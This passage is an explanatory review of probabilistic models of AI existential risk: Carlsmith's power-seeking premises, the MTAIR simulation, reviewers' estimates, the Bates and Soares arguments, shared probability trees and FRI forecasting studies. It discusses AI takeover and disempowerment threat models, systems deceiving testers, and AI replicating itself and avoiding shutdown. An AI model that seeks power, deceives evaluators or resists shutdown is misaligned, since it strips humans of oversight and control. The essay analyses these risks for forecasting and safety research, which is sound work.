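Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without anything that plans. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. He thought training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests should reveal many problems unless a system actively deceives its testers. The fourth and fifth premises depend largely on how people react. He expected warning shots before any failure that caused a trillion dollars of damage, and that much damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from disempowerment. But he was pessimistic about international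 coordination and expected less responsible developers to take risks that others would feel pressure to match.

He also warned readers not to rely on the 5%. When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The product is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

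In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The revised report still gives the original six probabilities, so readers can't see which changed. But even if the first two premises became certain, the other four probabilities would multiply to only 9.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about the later premises too.

### Seven conditions and six sliders

The MTAIR article lists seven conditions for catastrophe but has sliders for only six probabilities. The extra condition, listed after the third premise, is that people actually build and deploy misaligned APS systems. Carlsmith includes this in his fourth premise, so the fourth slider represents the probability that somebody deploys a misaligned system and the system then does enormous damage.

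Users can easily miss this because the article's next condition is that misaligned systems are capable of causing a large catastrophe "upon deployment", which sounds as if users should take deployment for granted. Suppose the chance of deployment is 80% and the chance of trillion-dollar damage after deployment is 81%. The correct entry is their product, 65%, the same as Carlsmith's. Entering 81% instead raises the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. The error is much larger for someone who expects developers to hold back. If the chance of deployment is only 20%, leaving it out multiplies the total by five.

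The word "capable" causes a further problem, because a system could be able to cause a catastrophe and never do so.

Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop also had trouble with the third premise. It compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, but doesn't rule out that careful developers have built aligned ones. Anyone estimating the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises therefore has to average over very different situations, including ones where aligned systems help with defence, where early warnings have already led to a strong response, and where a system takes over too fast for any response. The fellows also thought the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise fitted badly with a quiet takeover, in which people hand power to an AI by entirely lawful means. The fifth premise could then be true and the fourth false.

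### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Twelve published reviews include an overall probability, ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to over 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). For the third premise alone, Thorstad gave 0.1% and an anonymous software engineer gave 80%. Most reviewers considered the last premise nearly certain, but Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it only 50%. He thought the values of an uncontrolled AI might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones.

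*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%, which appears to be the product of the median answers to the six questions. The median of the twelve reviewers' own totals is about 3%. The two differ because the reviewer with the middle answer to one question usually doesn't have the middle answer to the next. The 9.15% figure is therefore about three times the typical reviewer's estimate of the risk.

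### A spread around each estimate

The team notes that AI experts often disagree by as much as 15% versus 80% on the same question, while two meteorologists seldom differ that much on the chance of rain. It therefore added a spread around each of the six probabilities to represent the meta-uncertainty it had planned to include in the 2021 map. The software treats the reviewers' answers to a question as a sample from a wider range of opinion and fits a curve called a logit-normal distribution to them.

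The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of about 2.2, and 10% about −2.2. The software models the logits with a normal distribution and then converts them back to probabilities, so no value can fall outside 0% to 100%. For example, a median of 40% with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logit scale puts about two-thirds of the values between 13% and 75%.

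A Monte Carlo simulation then multiplies random draws from the six spreads. The article's main results are easy to mix up because they use different experts and different amounts of spread.

| Result | Whose estimates | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Carlsmith's | none |
| 9.15% | the median of all reviewers | none |
| 10% of draws above 17%, and 5% above 27% | the median of all reviewers | the spread among reviewers |
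| median of about 0.75% | Carlsmith's | the widest on the plot |

In the last row, Carlsmith's six central estimates stay the same, but as the spread around them widens, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, and it would keep falling beyond the edge of the plot. Greater uncertainty about the estimates therefore seems to lower the risk.

### Why a lower median does not mean less risk

Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, and you think the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely cases, in which the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9% and the mean is 25%.

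The mean is the figure to use for decisions. In 400 imagined worlds, 100 for each case, the catastrophe happens in about 1, 9, 9 and 81, which is 100 in total, or 25%. If you were certain that both probabilities were 50%, the risk would also be 25%. Uncertainty about the probabilities lowers the median from 25% to 9% without changing the risk.

A standard formula for the mean of a product shows why:

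$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \text{cov}(x, y)$$

*E* is the mean, and the covariance, cov(*x*, *y*), measures how far *x* and *y* rise and fall together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Medians don't follow this rule. A single low factor is enough to make the product small, so most draws are low, while a few draws in which every factor is high raise the mean.

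The team calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion. It explains that the mean in its model drops very slightly only because the software holds each factor's median fixed. When the spread widens around a median of 95%, values can fall much further below the median than they can rise above it, so that factor's mean drops.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" argument

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, adapted Carlsmith's premises for a survey of 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and Bates used this lower median to argue that the risk was lower than people thought.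 The paper's headline figure was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean of odds, which averages their logarithms. A fall from 1% to 0.01% therefore shifts the average as much as a rise from 1% to 50%, so very low results pull it down a lot.

One reader replied that 7.6% of the draws gave a risk above 35%. Those draws alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 draws was about 9.7%. The geometric mean is the wrong average for someone who thinks any of the draws might be correct and has to decide how much to spend on prevention, though some people defend it as a way to combine forecasts from several experts.

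Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when our galaxy has so many stars. The method works there because people want to know the chance that the number of other civilisations is zero, which depends on the spread of possible numbers as well as their mean. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a god who flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is five billion, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. With AI, the uncertain quantity is already a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is its mean, so the spread around that mean doesn't change the answer.

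Describing each draw as a "world" we might live in, as Bates does, is also a problem. Each draw combines the opinions of up to six people, and a low draw is evidence about the world only if their disagreements reflect something real.

Bates's practical advice is better than the headline. If the risk could be either very low or very high, it is very useful to find out which. In the two-factor example, the risk falls from 25% to 5% if the first factor turns out to have a probability of 10%, and rises to 45% if that probability turns out to be 90%. One of the survey questions that best separated low totals from high ones was whether people could stop a misaligned AI from disempowering humanity. Self-described experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the other respondents put it at roughly even.

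### What the model loses by assuming independence

Carlsmith can multiply the six probabilities without assuming the events are independent, because each probability is conditional on the premises before it. The software, however, draws a separate value for each premise, which assumes that errors in the estimates are independent of one another.

If the two factors in the earlier example always move together, the only possible results are 1% and 81%, and the mean is 41% instead of 25%. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance. The MTAIR team acknowledges that the real covariances are probably not zero, but its model doesn't include them.

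The reviewers' answers suggest how much this matters. Nine of the twelve gave exact figures for all six premises. If we multiply each person's answers and average the nine products, we get 11.2%. If we instead average the answers to each question and then multiply, which would be valid if the answers were independent, we get 5.6%. Bates's survey shows a similar gap. The mean is 17.3% when each respondent's answers are kept together and 9.7% when the computer combines answers from different respondents.

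The gap arises because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. A reader of Bates's essay illustrated this with two imaginary experts, one who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and one who gives each 99%. Multiplying each expert's six answers gives totals of almost zero and 94%, which average to a 47% risk. Averaging the experts' answers at each step first and then multiplying gives 2.6%.

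Assuming independence also makes high totals look rarer than they are. When the model uses the spread found among reviewers, 5% of its results are above 27%, but three of the twelve reviewers (25%) gave totals of 30% or more. Twelve people is a small sample, but ignoring the correlations would produce this kind of error.

These are correlations between opinions, but facts can be correlated too. If AI advances very fast, there will be less time both to align it and to respond to its failures. Conditional probabilities should account for this, but only if the person estimating them imagines that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith lists failing to do so as a likely bias. For example, someone might estimate humanity's chances of recovering from a trillion-dollar failure with today's optimism, forgetting that several things would already have gone badly by then.

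There are at least two ways to fix the model. Each sample could use all of one reviewer's estimates, which would preserve the correlations but leave very few possible results. Or the model could include a node for something that affects several premises, such as the speed of AI progress. The 2021 map did this with its aliases, but the smaller model leaves out such nodes for simplicity.

### When survival needs several successes

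Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, like an AND gate, so catastrophe requires every condition to hold. In a disjunctive model, which is like an OR gate, any one condition is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that the total risk can't exceed the probability of the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, or be lower than that of the most likely condition in a disjunctive one.

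To see what happens to the median in a disjunctive model, suppose survival requires two successes, each with a chance of either 10% or 90%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophe needs two failures | Survival needs two successes |
|---|---|---|
| Each chance is known to be 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Each is 10% or 90%, independently: median | 9% | 91% |
| Each is 10% or 90%, independently: mean | 25% | 75% |
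| Each is 10% or 90%, moving together: mean | 41% | 59% |

Adding uncertainty now raises the median risk, whereas it lowers the median in the other model. Someone who relied on medians would therefore reach opposite conclusions in the two models about whether uncertainty is a reason to worry.

The MTAIR team calls this a framing effect, but rewording alone doesn't cause it. Carlsmith rewrote his premises in positive form ("there won't be strong incentives" and so on) and got the same result, a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The columns in the table contain different claims about the world. Catastrophe requires everything to go badly in the left column, but only one thing in the right.

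The case for the left-hand column is that people have survived earlier dangers without a complete plan. Carlsmith says a serious AI failure could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and notes that a few well-known accidents did much to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. The MTAIR team adds that forecasters may have "sleepwalk bias", underestimating how hard people will work to prevent a predicted disaster. People also often mistake a warning about what will happen unless we act for a forecast that it will happen.

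*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) argues the opposite and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Soares thinks the developers of advanced AI must find a way to use it that stops anyone else's AI from destroying the world, solve the technical problem of alignment, and run their organisations well enough to carry out the plan. In his view, failing at any one of these is enough for ruin. He doubts that a warning shot would help much, because he thinks governments handled the warning of COVID-19 badly.

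Soares accepts that these successes are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to manage one would probably manage the others. If survival takes three independent successes, each with a 30% chance, the chance of survival is 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that humanity proves competent, in which case each success has a 90% chance, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each success still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of survival rises to 18%. Correlation makes catastrophe more likely in Carlsmith's model and less likely in Soares's, because it raises the probability of whichever outcome needs several things to happen together.

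The choice between the two structures depends partly on questions that other maps treat separately. If AI takes off fast and a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, survival requires many things to go right. If progress is gradual and failures are correctable, there are many ways to survive. The MTAIR team thought users should be unsure which structure is right and wanted to run models of both kinds side by side, but built only Carlsmith's model.

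### Reviewers who rejected the decomposition

A few reviewers didn't accept Carlsmith's six steps, and the model leaves their entries blank. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) instead uses a three-premise version from the report's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 85% | 6% |
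| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| Total | 5% | 77% | |

The last column replaces one of Carlsmith's figures at a time, and changing the figure for the third premise makes the most difference. Carlsmith imagines failures that get worse over time and that people may manage to contain. Soares thinks there is only a narrow range in which an AI could do great damage and still be stoppable. In his example, an AI that can design tiny machines able to kill everyone at once is beyond that range, while one that gets 90% of the way may do no harm at all. Carlsmith answered that most technologies, including aeroplanes, began with poor versions that gradually improved. Their disagreement is therefore largely about sudden jumps in ability, which are not covered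 by Carlsmith's six premises.

Soares considered even 77% too low, partly because of the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency to split a claim into many steps, give each a modest probability, and get a product that is too low. Someone who won't go above 90% on any premise can't get more than 53% from six of them, however strong the evidence. Whoever draws the diagram chooses the number of steps, so that number shouldn't affect the answer.

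Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, made the related complaint that Carlsmith's steps describe how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Stopping one dangerous system doesn't end the danger if dozens of other groups can build another. Lifland suspected that this framing biased Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates.

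Leaving out the people who rejected the steps also lowers the average. The nine reviewers with complete answers have a mean of 11%, which rises to 15% when the overall estimates of the other three are included (Soares's 77%, about 2% from the philosopher David Wallace, and almost zero from an anonymous computer scientist). Even reviewers who answered every question may have objections that their answers don't show. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the total risk at 65%.

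The main limit of the model's meta-uncertainty is that it puts a spread around six numbers but leaves out the possibility that the model should use different ones. A user who disagrees with the structure can only adjust the sliders until the total looks right, and by then the individual settings no longer match their labels.

### Outside-view arguments

The team tried to allow for such flaws by adding "outside views", which judge a prediction by how similar predictions have turned out. It discusses five groups of comparable claims:

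- A more intelligent species tends to displace others, as humans have done.
- Past predictions of human extinction have been wrong.
- Any particular century is unlikely to be the most important in history.
- Long-range forecasts made without feedback have a poor record.
- People often overestimate how much a new technology will change society.

The first of these supports concern about AI, and the others mostly count against it. But the team also reports an argument that the present is an unusual time, because economic growth can't continue at today's rate for more than a few thousand years.

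The team included outside views partly because of a forecasting tournament that brought together AI safety specialists and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. The two groups agreed on many predictions about AI's near future but still disagreed about existential risk after discussing it. The team took this as a sign of general scepticism towards long, abstract arguments, and none of Carlsmith's premises covered that scepticism.

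In the diagram, dashed arrows run from these considerations to the outside-view estimates. The arrows are reminders for the user and don't affect the software's calculations. The user reads the arguments, estimates the risk, and decides how much weight to give Carlsmith's model relative to the outside view. Suppose the outside-view estimate is 1%. If the software takes a simple weighted average and Carlsmith's 5.1% gets three times as much weight, the result is 4.1%. With equal weights, which the workshop's participants preferred, it is 3.1%.

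Nothing in the model helps the user choose these weights. Carlsmith had already tried to allow for outside views in his six probabilities. He felt that detailed visions of the future were usually wrong, and he knew that most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it. Anyone who enters his figures and then adds a sceptical outside view therefore risks counting the same doubt twice.

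## Probability trees for comparing people's views

Readers can enter their own probabilities in some trees. If two people fill in the same tree, they can see which answers account for the difference between their total risk estimates of, say, 2% and 40%. This works only if both accept the tree's branches, and some of Carlsmith's reviewers refused to accept his six premises as branches.

### Two early examples

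The Map of AI Futures is an interactive flowchart. Its boxes contain questions (white), intermediate states (grey), and final outcomes that are bad (red), ambiguous (yellow) or good (green). Readers use sliders to set the probability of each answer, assuming events have reached that question, and the site calculates the probability of reaching every box.

One reader's slider settings gave an 8.9% chance of extinction, a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, and a 90% chance of ambiguous outcomes. The reader's overall view was similar on extinction (10%) but far more optimistic otherwise, with 88% on utopia and 2% on outcomes in between. The reader suspected that the map lacked some important paths. The map's creator had planned a feature for comparing two people's estimates but ran out of time and published the site without it.

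A second example is a tree that splits three estimates by Paul Christiano into mutually exclusive branches, which shows how the estimates relate. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period.

| Branch | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
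| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die for other reasons | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows add up to 22%, the first and third to 20%, and the first four to 46%. So someone who quotes Christiano's 20% and someone who quotes his 46% may seem to disagree when they are describing the same view. One reader objected to treating the last row as the chance of a good future, because a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years and then ends is neither good nor irreversible.

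### The doom-debate map

*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, May 2026) presents a tree for comparing views on AI catastrophe. It was built by a team from the 2026 edition of AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme for AI safety projects. The team wanted the tree to accommodate estimates of extinction risk from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 99.99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

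The team wanted a structure that people with such different views could all accept, a requirement it calls "worldview independence". It concluded that every part of the structure had to be a mathematical statement, and built the tree from one formula:

$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(E \mid \neg A)$$

*E* is the event someone is worried about, *A* is a set of possible worlds, such as those where AI makes *E* more likely, and ¬*A* is all the other worlds. The formula is true for any event and any way of dividing up the worlds, so people can only disagree about which divisions are useful. The team chose four:

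1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely?
2. If so, does most of the danger come from one AI or from several?
3. If it comes from one, does that AI have an internal model of the danger it is causing?
4. If it has such a model, does it expect the catastrophe to happen?

The third split separates out systems that don't know what they are doing, such as a simple missile detector that a nuclear power has trusted to order retaliation. The fourth separates an AI that knowingly causes a catastrophe from one that does so by mistake. While working on the tree, the team noticed it had been assuming that a dangerous AI would intend harm, and it began to take mistakes by powerful, otherwise aligned AIs more seriously. To illustrate how a very capable agent could make such a mistake, the team suggests that a chimpanzee might think humans are too clever to cause climate change.

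Users also choose the event and the period, for example human extinction within 30 years. They can put a single number on a whole branch if they don't want to fill in the details.

### Two people on one tree

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely. If it does, she gives a 55% chance that the danger comes mainly from several AIs. If it comes mainly from one AI, she gives a 75% chance that this AI has an internal model and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it expects the catastrophe. She then estimates the risk at the end of each branch. These numbers are invented.

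| End of branch | Chance of this world | Risk in this world | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make it more likely | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Several AIs | 44% | 10% | 4.4 points |
| One AI without an internal model | 9% | 5% | 0.45 points |
| One AI that expects the catastrophe | 18% | 50% | 9 points |
| One AI that doesn't expect it | 9% | 20% | 1.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 15.85% |

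The site's sensitivity analysis shows how fast the total changes when a user changes one number. For the risk at the end of a branch, this rate equals the probability of being in that branch. In the team's example, raising the risk with several AIs from 10% to 15% raises one person's total by 2.2 percentage points. That person must therefore give the branch a probability of 2.2/5, or 0.44, as Ana does.

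At a split, the effect of moving probability from one side to the other depends on how much the risk differs between them. Ana's average risk is 31.25% if the danger comes from one AI and 10% if it comes from several, so each percentage point she moves from "several" to "one" adds 0.8 × 0.2125, or 0.17 percentage points, to her total risk.

Which number is most worth investigating depends on both how much it affects the total and how wrong it might be. A 1-point change in Ana's estimate of the risk with several AIs changes her total by 0.44 points, while the same change in her estimate of the risk from an AI that expects the catastrophe changes it by 0.18 points. But if she might be wrong by 2 points about the first and by 30 about the second, the first error could change her total by 0.9 points and the second by 5.4.

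Crux analysis compares two people's views by swapping one answer at a time. Ben's total is 19.8%. His answers match Ana's except for the four below.

| Disagreement | Ana | Ben | Ana's total with Ben's answer | Ben's total with Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger comes from several AIs | 55% | 60% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Risk with several AIs | 10% | 15% | 18.1% | 17.4% |
| An AI with an internal model expects the catastrophe | 67% | 50% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
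| Risk from an AI that expects it | 50% | 80% | 21.3% | 16.2% |

The last row is their main crux. If either persuades the other on the first or third row, their totals move further apart, because Ben's answers there imply less risk even though his total is higher. The site marks such cases with bars pointing left.

The effects of Ana's four changes add up to 5.4 points, but the gap between her and Ben is just under 4 points, because changing a branch's weight also changes how much its risk adds to the total. After settling one crux, Ana and Ben should run the analysis again.

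The site also offers ready-made worldviews for prominent people. An AI generated these from public statements, and Herrington and colleagues warn that those people haven't endorsed them. A user could therefore find a crux between their own view and one that nobody holds.

### Ranges

Users can enter a range instead of a single number. Suppose Ana gives 5% to 15% for the risk with several AIs and 30% to 70% for the risk from an AI that expects the catastrophe. The "worst case" setting treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values, so her total ranges from about 10% to 22%.

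The "independent" setting treats them as 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. This narrows the range to roughly 12% to 20%, because one answer is often too high when the other is too low. The team generally recommends this setting, but like the MTAIR project's simulation of Carlsmith's premises, it ignores correlated errors. If Ana's two answers always moved together, for instance because both depended on whether people can control any advanced AI, the correct range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would be 10% to 22%.

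### What the four splits leave out

One commenter called the question about an internal model "basically irrelevant" and named three that mattered more: how fast takeoff will be, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction risk seriously. Another thought that the last two splits had no bearing on the risk, and that it depended mostly on whether states agree to a strong treaty banning dangerous development and on how hard alignment is.

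Herrington replied that the internal-model question came from realising that "AI" includes old systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. He also pointed out that users can change the time period. This doesn't answer the point about takeoff, since two people can both choose 30 years and still disagree about whether the decisive change takes a week or a decade. One reader wanted specialised AIs and misaligned superintelligence to be treated separately. Herrington conceded that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

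Users can still take a treaty into account, but only in their heads. Suppose one person gives a 40% chance of a treaty and puts the risk at 5% with it and 30% without it. Another gives an 80% chance of a treaty and puts the risk at 15% with it and 40% without it. Both therefore enter a risk of 20%. The crux analysis then shows no disagreement, although they differ on how likely a treaty is and how much danger would remain.

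The formula would work just as well with a split between worlds with and without a treaty, so "worldview independence" doesn't explain these omissions. The team had to keep the tree small, and its choice of four splits, three of which concern the AI itself, reflects a view about what matters.

A participant in the same project makes a similar complaint in *are we locked into p doom*. An earlier version of the tree had a dozen boxes about the AI's abilities and only two about its surroundings, where the harm would take place. Like the MTAIR team, the participant wants people to agree on definitions before giving probabilities, and calls estimates made without that agreement "intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure".

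The published tree has this problem too, because it doesn't specify how likely an AI must think a catastrophe is to count as "expecting" one. An AI that accepts a 99% chance of destroying humanity clearly expects a catastrophe, but it is unclear whether one that knowingly takes a 40% chance does.

The participant's alternative multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions in the world can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that they get worse faster than people can correct them ("lock-in"). This accounts for society's ability to respond, which the team's tree leaves out. But the participant multiplies overall probabilities where the formula needs conditional ones. If powerful AI has a 20% chance, and lock-in has a 10% chance overall but 40% with powerful AI, multiplying the overall probabilities gives a 2% chance of both, when the correct figure is 8%. The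 definition of lock-in is also too broad, because it would include the start of most epidemics, when things get worse faster than people can respond.

### Exclusive branches and gradual disempowerment

The team describes its branches as both independent and mutually exclusive, but they can't be both. If the branches for one AI and several AIs in Ana's tree were independent, the chance that both are true would be the product of their separate chances, 0.45 × 0.55, or about 25%. The actual chance is zero, because each branch rules out the other. The mistake doesn't affect the total, because the formula only needs branches that exclude one another and cover every case.

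Keeping the branches apart is harder in practice. The first split depends on whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely overall, not on whether AI would cause it. Suppose AI cuts the risk of catastrophe through war or pandemic from 5% to 1% but adds a 2% risk of its own. The total falls to 3%, so this world belongs in the branch where AI doesn't raise the overall risk, even though AI accounts for two-thirds of the remaining risk. Herrington and colleagues say they found this split hard to define and debated it among themselves.

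Gradual disempowerment is on the team's list of threats that people disagree about, but the tree has no branch for it. The best fit is "Several AIs", since no single system is responsible for it. That branch doesn't split further, so it combines a user's estimate for gradual disempowerment with those for wars between AIs and for several AIs conspiring against people. In Ana's tree this branch has 44% of the weight.

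If a user chooses "everyone dies" as the event, a world in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control counts as safe. A process without a clear final moment is also hard to place inside or outside a 30-year limit.

### Trees built from expert interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tried to find the splits that matter most by asking experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100 as the final outcome. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that would greatly change their estimates and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 or 2070. The researchers turned these into 75 precisely worded questions.

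They scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. For an event with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Uncertainty is zero when someone puts the risk at 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. They would raise their risk estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Their uncertainty is 0.500 now and would average 0.490 once they knew the answer, a reduction of about 2%. So a question can get a low score even if one of its answers would change the person's estimate by eight points.

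Eight superforecasters made quick forecasts on the 75 questions, and the researchers used these forecasts and other rankings to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is good evidence that interviewing people produces better questions than choosing popular ones, although popular questions aren't meant to be warning signs of extinction.

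The ranking within the list is much less reliable. The superforecasters and a separate group of 11 concerned experts both gave the highest score for 2030 to "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely, or accessing their money, the internet, housing or jobs. But the superforecasters' average of 3.55% depends heavily on one person, whose score was 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven averaged about 0.5%.

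On another question, the two groups would change their risk estimates in opposite directions. If there is no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimates by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that AGI probably didn't exist at all. Two people could put this question on a shared tree, agree on how likely each answer is, and still draw opposite conclusions from the result.

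The superforecasters also filled in a full tree for four of the questions, giving a probability for each of the 16 combinations of answers. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, and it would be 10.7 times as high if all four warning signs appeared and 0.3 times as high if none did. The average had been 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold since then, perhaps because of events or because they had thought through the scenarios.

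The experts never completed a comparable tree because the researchers asked only the superforecasters to do this laborious task. In August 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened the most informative questions to the public under the title *Conditional Trees*.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes a related FRI study in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked together to find the cruxes of their strong disagreement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they debated online, held video calls in pairs, and proposed questions that would be answered by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

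The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. The table gives the median risk each group would assign after learning the answers to some of the proposed questions.

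| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

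The question in the first row was one of the best for bringing the groups together. Its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments. A demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise their median estimate, but only to 1%.

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a change of mind among people you trust suggests that they have seen new evidence. But the question doesn't identify that evidence, so it doesn't help researchers much in deciding what to investigate.

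The timing of the questions also limited what the study could find. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because that alone would put today's risk above 0.1%. The sceptics therefore couldn't expect large changes in their estimates, however good the questions were.

Answers could also depend on how long people thought. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk was 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. In a version of the question that allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. Such disasters would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting, and the group's estimate seems to have depended on which effect it had in mind.

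The study did more to show where the two groups disagreed than to bring their views closer. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

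That last question is close to a question about disempowerment, which the study's definition of existential catastrophe mostly excludes. The definition requires extinction, or a million years with either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion. A large, prosperous population permanently ruled by AI wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think an AI takeover without such a collapse was more likely.

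A journal version of the study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The groups' past accuracy doesn't show which one to believe either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI checked 38 forecasts from its 2022 tournament on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

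*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* offers another explanation for why such exercises persuade so few people: those who disagree often divide up the possible futures differently. If so, it would help for each person to draw their own tree before they compare numbers. Ana might split on the number of AIs and Ben on whether there is a treaty, and each could then try to put probabilities on the other's tree.

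### A catalogue of threat models

*Solving the Right Problem*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a systematic review rather than another shared tree. It collects existing accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, called "threat models", and the categories researchers use to sort them. It covers documents that develop a causal pathway to catastrophe or a way of classifying such pathways. It excludes documents that only cite other people's threat models, or that propose safety measures while taking the threat for granted.

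The reviewers registered their method in advance and searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. They then asked experts to suggest anything missing, including books and blog posts. The review is the first stage of a project to identify gaps and work towards consensus among researchers. In May 2026 the reviewers were still collecting suggestions and had not finished reviewing the documents on their list.

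## Diagrams of accumulating damage and structural risk
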